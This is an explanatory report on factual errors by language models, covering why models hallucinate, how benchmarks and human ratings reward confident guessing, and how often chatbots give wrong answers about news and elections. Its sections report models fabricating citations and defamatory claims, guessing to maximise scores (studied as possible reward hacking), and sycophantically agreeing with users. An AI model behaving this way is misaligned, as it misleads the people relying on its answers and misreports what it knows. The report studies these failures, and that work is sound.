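# Factual errors by language models and the harm they do to people, science, education and elections

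## What counts as a factual error and how it becomes a harm

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to answer people's questions. Some of their answers contain false statements, written in the same even tone as the true ones. Researchers have mostly counted these statements, and there is much less evidence about how much harm they do.

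*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) cites a widely reported case in which ChatGPT invented reports of sexual harassment by a university law professor. In a hypothetical case, a voter asks a chatbot for the registration deadline, is given a date one week after the real one, and cannot vote. When Alkaissi and McFarlane tested ChatGPT as an aid to academic writing in early 2023, they asked it for evidence and got five references. None of the five papers existed, and the index numbers beside the titles belonged to unrelated work.

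The professor can be harmed by a chatbot's false answer without ever having used a chatbot, but the voter is harmed only if they trust the answer they get. A scientist who checks the five references loses an hour, and one who doesn't may publish them.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

In Fisher's (2024) simplified account, training gives each word a position in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might share coordinates on a dimension for being alive and differ on one for the noises they make. Given the words "The dog barks at the", the model computes which words are likely to follow. "Cat" and "postman" are both likely, so the model picks one with some randomness and repeats the process with the longer sentence. It never looks up a record in this process. It still often produces true sentences, because "The capital of France is Paris" appears far more often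 in the training text than "The capital of France is Berlin".

A chatbot without web search has only the user's words and the patterns it learned in training, so it has no access to anything that happened after its training text ends. A chatbot with web search adds a step called retrieval. The software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the resulting pages, and the model writes its answer from that text, usually with links. AI overviews, the machine-written summaries above ordinary search results, work in much the same way. Retrieval can supply this year's deadline, and the links give the reader sources to check.

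Connecting a language model to a search engine also allows a new kind of mistake, in which the answer links to a real source but misreports it. Wachter and colleagues give an example from December 2023, when Microsoft's search engine Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Asked why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson was indicted, Bing described a political scandal, although Johnson had not been indicted. The answer linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump, and it conflated the two men.

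### Kinds of wrong answer

A factual error is a statement in a model's answer that conflicts with established facts, whatever its cause. A fabrication is a factual error about something that does not exist, such as an event, person, quotation or source. Alansari and Luqman (2025) illustrate the difference in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. An answer that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia contradicts the known fact that the capital is Riyadh, while naming Sarah Collins as the first person on Mars, in 2022, is a fabrication.

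Other wrong answers are easier to miss. An outdated answer presents something that was once true as if it still were, such as a registration deadline that the legislature has since moved. An incomplete answer contains no false statement but omits something the reader needs, such as the fact that a paper form must arrive by the deadline, not just be postmarked by then. A study that counts only false statements will miss such omissions, but Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that omissions can create a harmful false belief just as a falsehood can.

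A wrongly sourced answer cites a source that does not support its claim, though the claim itself may be true. In the extreme case, the source is an invented reference, a work that does not exist. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, group fabricated and misattributed sources together as referential errors. But a reader can catch an invented paper by searching for it, whereas finding out that a real paper doesn't support the claim requires reading it.

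A model can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or writes that it does not know. Abstention is not an error, but it leaves the reader without the information.

False information is disinformation when the person spreading it intends to deceive, and misinformation when they don't. A voter who passes on a chatbot's wrong deadline in good faith spreads misinformation, but a campaign worker who posts the same sentence knowing the date is wrong spreads disinformation.

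### From error to harm

An error on a screen injures nobody by itself. A person has to see it, believe it, and act on it or repeat it to someone else, and then somebody has to come to harm as a result. The expected harm from one answer is a product:

**H = P(error) × P(seen | error) × P(believed | seen) × P(used | believed) × P(injury | used) × C**

The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. "Used" covers both acting on an error and repeating it. C is the average severity of an injury, in whatever unit suits the case, such as money, lost votes or days in hospital. Multiplying H by the number of answers gives the total harm. A factor close to zero can bring the whole product close to zero, so a high error rate can do little damage. A rare error can still do a lot of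 damage if the other factors are large enough.

Researchers usually measure only the first factor. The standard method is an audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to AI systems, or checks a fixed set of documents, and counts the errors. An audit can be done without users, but measuring the later factors requires someone to watch what people do with an answer. Injuries tend to surface one at a time, when a person complains or sues. These cases show that harm can happen but not how often, because nobody counts the readers who saw a similar error and ignored it.

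The factors also affect one another. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people would come to rely on it. In the formula, the first factor is fifty times smaller for the more accurate model, so the product of its other factors must be more than fifty times larger for it to do more harm. Greater belief alone could make up the difference only if readers of the less accurate model believed fewer than one in fifty of its false answers. The argument is more convincing for total harm than for harm per answer, because people ask more questions, and more important ones, of a system they trust.

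Some harms fall outside the chain because they occur without anyone believing the error. The scientist who doubts the five references still loses an hour looking for them, and an accused person may suffer distress even if no reader believes the accusation. The formula also gives gross harm, so it counts the harm to a voter misinformed by a chatbot even if the voter would otherwise have asked an equally misinformed neighbour and been no better off.

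### How researchers classify the harms

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sort 21 risks into six areas. One area, misinformation harms, has three parts. The first is false belief itself, including the loss of shared trust when many people hold false beliefs. The second is material harm, as when a wrong dosage leads someone to take too much of a medicine, or wrong traffic rules cause an accident abroad. The third is advice that leads users to do something unethical or illegal that they would not otherwise have done. Disinformation falls under malicious uses, and excessive trust in human-like chatbots falls under a third area. The scheme therefore cleanly separates deliberate from accidental falsehood, but it puts errors in one area and much of the reason people believe them in another.

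*LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) groups harms by the stage at which they arise, from the collection of training data to use in hospitals and schools. It puts factual errors under "quality and reliability" and misinformation and disinformation under "content-based" harms, though a wrong registration deadline fits both. Its evidence on quality and reliability is largely error rates and similar test results, so what it lists as a harm is mostly the first factor of the formula.

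*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classifies the errors themselves. Its categories include fabricated entities and "temporal disorientation", as well as defamation and legal inaccuracies, which it places under ethical violations. The false report about the law professor is a fabricated text that also defames a person, so a count that treats fabrication and defamation as alternatives will be inaccurate.

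### Injury to one person and damage to shared knowledge

Existing law has ways of dealing with a false accusation against a named person. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned with the harm from errors too small for anyone to sue over. They use the term "careless speech" for text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven defects. The defects are factual inaccuracy, unrepresentative sources, incompleteness, no sign of uncertainty, no references, references unconnected to the text, and inaccurate summaries of the material cited.

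Careless speech is much broader than factual error. It includes a true answer without references and an accurate account of a philosophical debate that draws only on Western authors. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech, which makes it hard to count.

They distinguish the immediate harm to a person who is misinformed from a collective harm that builds slowly, as majority accounts of history crowd out minority ones and machine-written text spreads online and enters the training data of later models. Adding up H over millions of answers would miss part of this. When a million people consult different books, their mistakes differ and someone is likely to notice, but if they all consult one model, many may acquire the same mistake, leaving fewer people to correct it.

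The argument is plausible, but it relies much more on how models work than on any measured decline in what people know. Wachter and colleagues write that a full account of the collective harms would be impossible at this stage. Their examples come from 2023 systems, and their remark that many models cannot produce references from source texts does not apply well to chatbots that retrieve sources.

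### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Most researchers call a model's false or unsupported statements hallucinations. In psychology the word means seeing or hearing something that is not there. In computing, Alansari and Luqman apply it to fluent text that is inaccurate or that lacks support in external evidence. Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination. They describe an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. If the reference text does not give the date, the addition counts as a hallucination even if it is true. A published hallucination rate may therefore include true statements as well as errors.

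Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" for a different reason. A person who hallucinates misperceives the world, but a language model perceives nothing and produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. These philosophers also worry that the metaphor wrongly suggests better input would fix the problem, and that it lets companies blame the model. They prefer "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. Unlike a liar, who tries to hide the truth, Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores it, like a politician who praises a town's people without knowing or caring whether they deserve it. Since a model may have no intentions, these philosophers distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which is not. They think chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

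Fisher thinks the comparison is broadly right but incomplete. Indifference seems to be a state of mind. Even if it is only the absence of an attitude, something without intentions is arguably not a speaker, and so cannot bullshit any more than wind whistling "shhh" through the trees can. She proposes a test that does not require a mind, under which a system bullshits when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a claim it has not first assessed for truth. Whether a model does so then depends on how its makers build it. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. This is one prompt tried twice, and Fisher does not know what changed in between, but it illustrates how one version of a system could count as bullshitting when another does not.

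Wachter and colleagues reject "bullshit" on similar grounds. They argue that the word suits an unconstrained model, but that developers now train models for accuracy among other goals, so truth has some influence on their output. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for concepts that identify specific faults instead of a blanket moral judgement. Such concepts are more useful for measuring harm, because an invented reference and an outdated deadline need different checks by different people, and neither "hallucination" nor "bullshit" distinguishes between them.

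## Why language models state falsehoods, and on which subjects

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Models seldom make this mistake about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears many times in their training text.

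The paper explains why models lack some facts and why they guess. Models can also make errors without guessing, by repeating an outdated fact, misusing a web page, or going along with a false assumption in the question.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Developers train a chatbot's model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and answer helpfully, often by rewarding the answers that people or other programs rate highly. The statistical argument concerns pretraining and makes the idealized assumption that every statement in the training text is true.

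Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The bound is then:

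**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as valid and those statements' share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

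The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes its statements. A false statement that passes as valid has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. True statements that the model rates as errors add to the bound in a different way. Suppose they make up a tenth of the text and therefore a twentieth of the test. About a tenth of a calibrated model's output must then be statements it rates as unlikely, and nearly all of those are false if errors far outnumber truths.

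A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V|/|E|, is about half a percent. If the birthday is missing from the training text, a model can do no better than chance in the test. If that text also nearly always gives dates and seldom admits ignorance, err_iiv for such people is close to one half, and the model's error rate on their birthdays is close to 100%. Spelling is different because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words.

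The number of people in the missing group depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the total number of statements of that kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first connected this rate to hallucination. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The share of the sample made up of these one-off items is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

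Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new questions, if they follow the same distribution, will be about someone whose birthday the text never gives. A model could memorise all 100 million statements and still have only a 1 in 365 chance of answering each of those questions correctly. The full theorem subtracts about half a percentage point for the limited number of possible dates, about 1.5 points for sampling error, and δ, which leaves an error rate of at least 18% minus δ. With only 1,000 statements, the sampling term would be larger than 100% and the bound would be useless.

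The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing altogether, so the model does not necessarily get the one-off facts themselves wrong. In controlled simulations, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen once, starting from about zero. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the text, halved hallucination in some cases but made the model less calibrated, which the bound allows for through δ.

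Language models can make errors even when the answer follows a simple rule. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

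The theory explains less about errors that a model copies from its sources. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework does not distinguish true statements from false ones, because it counts anything in the training distribution as a fact. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper does make the distinction, but it assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect real text to raise error rates.

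### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when pretraining didn't give it the information it needs to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

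They propose that tests deduct t/(1−t) points for an error, where t is the confidence required, and announce this in the question. With t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 and the model does better to abstain. In general, a guess pays only if its chance of being right is above t. (The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2.)

Developers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. Nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, so a model may score higher by making something up than by saying "I don't know".

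Benchmarks influence a model indirectly, because developers keep the data and methods that raise its scores. Human ratings have a more direct effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these ratings and then use it to train the chatbot, so the chatbot learns to favor confident, fluent answers too.

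Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, GPT-5-mini is far ahead, at −4.8 against −56.2 per hundred questions.

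### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that fabrication comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, rather than from incentives. On this view, a transformer has to produce a next word whatever the question and has no internal way to tell knowledge from ignorance. Where the training text contains little on a subject, it fills the gap with whatever fits the pattern, and only an outside checker can eliminate fabrication. The evidence comes largely from Ackermann and Emanuilov's own earlier experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a program that compares each claim with a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails.

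Those experiments support the use of outside checkers, but they don't show that a model cannot learn when to abstain. A model can produce the words "I don't know" just as it produces any others. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this but argue that a model can only imitate abstention, without detecting when it is appropriate.

The figures for GPT-5-mini suggest otherwise, because its abstentions fell mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it was told in the 2026 paper's test that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right. It answered an additional 62% of the questions, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the extra questions, compared with 43% of those it had answered before. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably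 calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

There is also a mathematical claim that hallucination is inevitable. Cossio summarises a proof that for any computable model, one can construct a set of correct answers that the model fails to match somewhere. But the proof allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every model must state falsehoods. Their program answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise abstains, so it never states a falsehood. No model can answer everything correctly, but a model can make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions.

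Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether rewards cause the guessing, using twelve versions of openly available models taken from before, during and after post-training. Each version answered 900 questions under four different prompts. On questions about real but obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated or unsupported citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at its end. Asking for citations raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the others. The low figures are partly due to answers that cited nothing. One model without post-training cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers.

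Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works, where inventing a source would be most rewarded. It did not, and training to follow instructions could explain the other results, since a model trained this way will produce two citations when someone asks for two. Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training. There is therefore much stronger evidence that scoring permits guessing than that it causes most of it.

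### Training text that has gone out of date

Training text ends at a fixed cutoff date, and *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* notes that some of the information in the text was already outdated by then. The statistical argument does not cover errors from outdated information, because it assumes that true statements stay true.

Repetition in the training text helps a model get well-known facts right, but it can cause errors when a fact has changed. If a state kept the same voter registration deadline for ten years and changed it shortly before the model's training cutoff, the old date may appear on hundreds of pages and the new one on a handful. A model that follows those frequencies will give the old date, probably with high confidence. Training a model to abstain when uncertain would do little to prevent this error, and asking it twice would probably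 produce the same wrong date both times.

### Retrieval that fails

Retrieval can give a model newer information than its training data, but the search may return last year's page, a page about someone with the same name, or a machine-written voter guide that is wrong. The model may also misread a good page, as Bing did with the article on Boris Johnson and Donald Trump. Or it may write a claim from patterns it learned in training and attach a link to a page that does not support it. Better search helps with the first kind of error, but the other two need different remedies because they can occur even when the search returns the right page.

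Alansari and Luqman think errors are especially likely when a model builds an answer from several sources, because the sources may conflict. For example, a county website and a newspaper might give different deadlines, one for postal registration and one for online, and the model has to determine that both are right.

In Naboulsi's study, a language model with web search checked whether the cited works existed. When its searches became less effective, it failed to confirm some real works, which biased its verdicts towards "fabricated". A system that treats a failed search as proof of absence can therefore deny that a real person, contest or paper exists.

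Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing decisive.

### Questions with a false premise

The question to Bing about why Johnson was indicted had a false premise, which a correct answer would have rejected. But in ordinary text, an explanation of the charges usually follows a question that begins "Why was he indicted", so training a model to continue text can lead it to supply one.

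Post-training can make this worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so developers who train on those ratings reward agreement along with helpfulness. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy. *A practical risk framework* warns scientists about it in particular, because a model may agree with a researcher's interpretation even when asked to criticize it.

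Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be no less prone to stating falsehoods. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of such models, cites evidence that training for reasoning can make a model less likely to refuse a question that has no answer. It calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random and count hallucinations, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

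When a user's question contains a false premise, a model's answer can do harm by seeming to confirm it. Someone who has heard a rumour that a neighbour was convicted of a crime, and asks when it happened, may get a date, which would seem to confirm the rumour.

### Rare facts and the people they concern

If models guess where they have little training text, their false statements should be most common on subjects that few people write about. Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and the minutes of town meetings, which cover private people and local politics, as places where a fact may appear only once. The date of a national election appears on many web pages, but the polling place for one precinct may appear only on a single county page. A scientific paper that nobody has cited may also be mentioned in very few places.

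In the harm formula, the chance of an error therefore rises as the number of people likely to see it falls. Few people will ask about a given private citizen, but those who do may be employers or neighbours, and they will find little to check the answer against. Errors about many obscure subjects, each with a small audience, can still add up to a large number. In the birthday example, a fifth of all questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

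The evidence for a link between rarity and error is good in theory and in simulations, but patchier in practice. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, in contrast to people's birthdays, which fits the link. A small test from November 2025 fits it too. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". But a few examples are not enough to calculate an error rate, and neither the examples nor the simulations measure errors about private people or local contests.

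Language models have been notorious for inventing references to publications. Yet most publications should appear more than once in training data, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles, authors and dates poorly compared with a database. If so, rarity is not the only cause of errors, and a model can also get a common fact wrong if it has to reproduce it exactly.

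Naboulsi's results are also evidence against assuming that models are reliable on famous subjects. The study compared works with fewer than 50 citations with well-known works, most of which had hundreds or thousands. With each stage of post-training, the odds of a fabricated or unsupported citation rose about 2.4-fold for the well-known works, and the rise for obscure works was not significantly steeper. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted difference, but a second, with fifteen model versions and an 83% chance, also found no significant difference. These results concern how fast the rates rose, not whether obscure works had a higher rate to begin with, and the models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

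Tests that could settle the matter have been slow to appear. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) found no earlier framework that measured restraint, resistance to hallucination and calibration together on questions about invented subjects, events after the training cutoff and hard-to-find facts. A useful test for voters or private citizens would also have to vary how often a subject appears in the training text while keeping the type of question the same.

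### What abstention and retrieval have achieved

GPT-5-mini's record on SimpleQA is the clearest sign that developers can get a model to abstain more, but it comes from a comparison of two finished products that differ in more than their training to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says GPT-5 has significantly fewer hallucinations, especially when it reasons, but that they still occur.

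The 2026 version of the Kalai paper also tested a remedy that needs no further training. In February 2026, four of the most capable models then available answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave its first answer if they did and abstained if they did not.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
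|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages of wrong answers are differences between rounded scores, so they may be off by a percentage point. With the check, each model avoided about two to four wrong answers for every correct answer it lost. Most people asking about a medicine or a deadline would accept that tradeoff. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

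Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, and the check now improved the score at every penalty. But when the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users don't announce a penalty, so a chatbot would have to infer from a question about voting that a wrong date would be harmful.

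Smaller models responded only partly to a plain instruction. When Naboulsi added to the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, but the abstention rate stayed near zero. The models mostly answered without a source, which avoids an invented reference but may leave the reader with an unsupported claim.

Naboulsi's most telling evidence on retrieval is a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found fabrication rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of case law before answering. Lawyers have an authoritative database to search, but there may be only one relevant page about a county election or a private person. If the search misses that page, the model has to guess or abstain.

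## How often AI answers are wrong

An error rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 30. Its wrong answers make up 10% of all the questions, 14% of the answers it gave, and 25% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The 10% is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions gets a false answer. The 25% shows how readily the model guesses when it doesn't know.

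A model's measured error rate also depends on the choice of questions. Testers usually pick hard ones, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. The error rate on such a test is not the chance that the next answer an ordinary user gets will be wrong.

### Tests without web search

Many of the "hallucination rates" in press reports come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. To answer one question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

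The model has to answer from memory, without web search, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades the answer. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

**incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)**

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a rate of 100%, and a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. One of the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, 8%, belongs to a very small model called LFM3-1.7B.

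Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that never answered would score zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the test in November 2025.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which does not mean that Astra gets 59% of questions wrong.

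Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, so it was wrong on about 4.6% of all questions (0.11 × 42%). Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so if c is the share of correct answers, c − 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.48. It was therefore correct on about 65% of all questions and wrong on about 17%.

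| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79% | 59% | 12–20% |

The hallucination rate for Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy and its net score of 67. Astra has a range because Artificial Analysis ranks its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's but doesn't give the number. Astra's accuracy should therefore be between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

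Fable 5.2 makes more than twice as many errors as Carbon but also gives 21 more correct answers per hundred questions. With a penalty of one point per error, as in the net score, Fable 5.2 is well ahead. The two score equally when the penalty is a little under three points, and above that Carbon is the better choice. Someone asking about a drug dose might reasonably prefer Carbon, while someone who intends to check every answer might prefer Fable 5.2.

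The hallucination rate can also make a small change look large, because its denominator leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8%, and the net score did not change.

Journalists often misstate what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that the model hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. That figure matches the one for Carbon at medium reasoning effort, and it is a percentage of only the questions that the model did not get right. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers were at most 2.3% of the total. The same mistake would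 do much more damage to Astra's reputation, because its share of wrong answers would be reported as 59% instead of 12–20%.

### Questions about the news

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news use one that can search the web, so tests of a chatbot's memory are a poor guide to the answers they get. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public-service broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots that can search. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a guide that the EBU and BBC published with the results.

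The EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the AI answers it studied had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Some answers had both problems, since the two figures add up to more than 45%. The best estimate of serious factual error in this study is therefore 20% rather than 45%. ASIS International notes that 81% of the answers had a problem if minor ones are included.

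Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in under 25% of those from each of the other assistants. Gemini's sourcing therefore considerably raised the average rate of significant issues across the assistants.

The broadcasters know their own reporting well, so they are good judges of whether an answer misrepresents it. They also compete with AI assistants for audiences. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism, and hope to continue the research on a rolling basis.

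Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council report a more favourable result from a study of same-day news, in which they put 2,100 questions to six chatbots across six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, though the researchers warn that the overall scores hide important weaknesses. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options and give a chatbot no chance to misquote anyone, so one that scores above 90% could still make many more errors in free text.

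### Forum AI and the figure of 90%

Forum AI, which develops technology for judging AI answers, put 3,136 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok before the 2026 US midterm elections. Its report *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error in about 30% of the 12,542 responses. The rate was about 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. On election questions, the overall rate was nearly 36% (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026) and Grok's was nearly 52% (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026).

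Forum AI's 36% figure covers voting-relevant topics that include Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures, so it is not the error rate for questions about how to vote. Other audits measure that rate separately.

The errors vary greatly in size. Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Other answers gave a share price that was a few dollars off. Both kinds count equally in an error rate. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 3.5% chance of being wrong, the error rate is 3.5% per claim but about 30% per answer.

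Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that the error rate in Forum AI's test was 44% for breaking news and 26% for "evergreen" questions, whose answers change slowly.

AI programs judged the responses, although Forum AI describes them as "expert-judged". The company first had experts define a good answer, then adjusted the programs until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time, which leaves disagreement on about one verdict in seven. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but ChatGPT's 9% is less certain than it looks.

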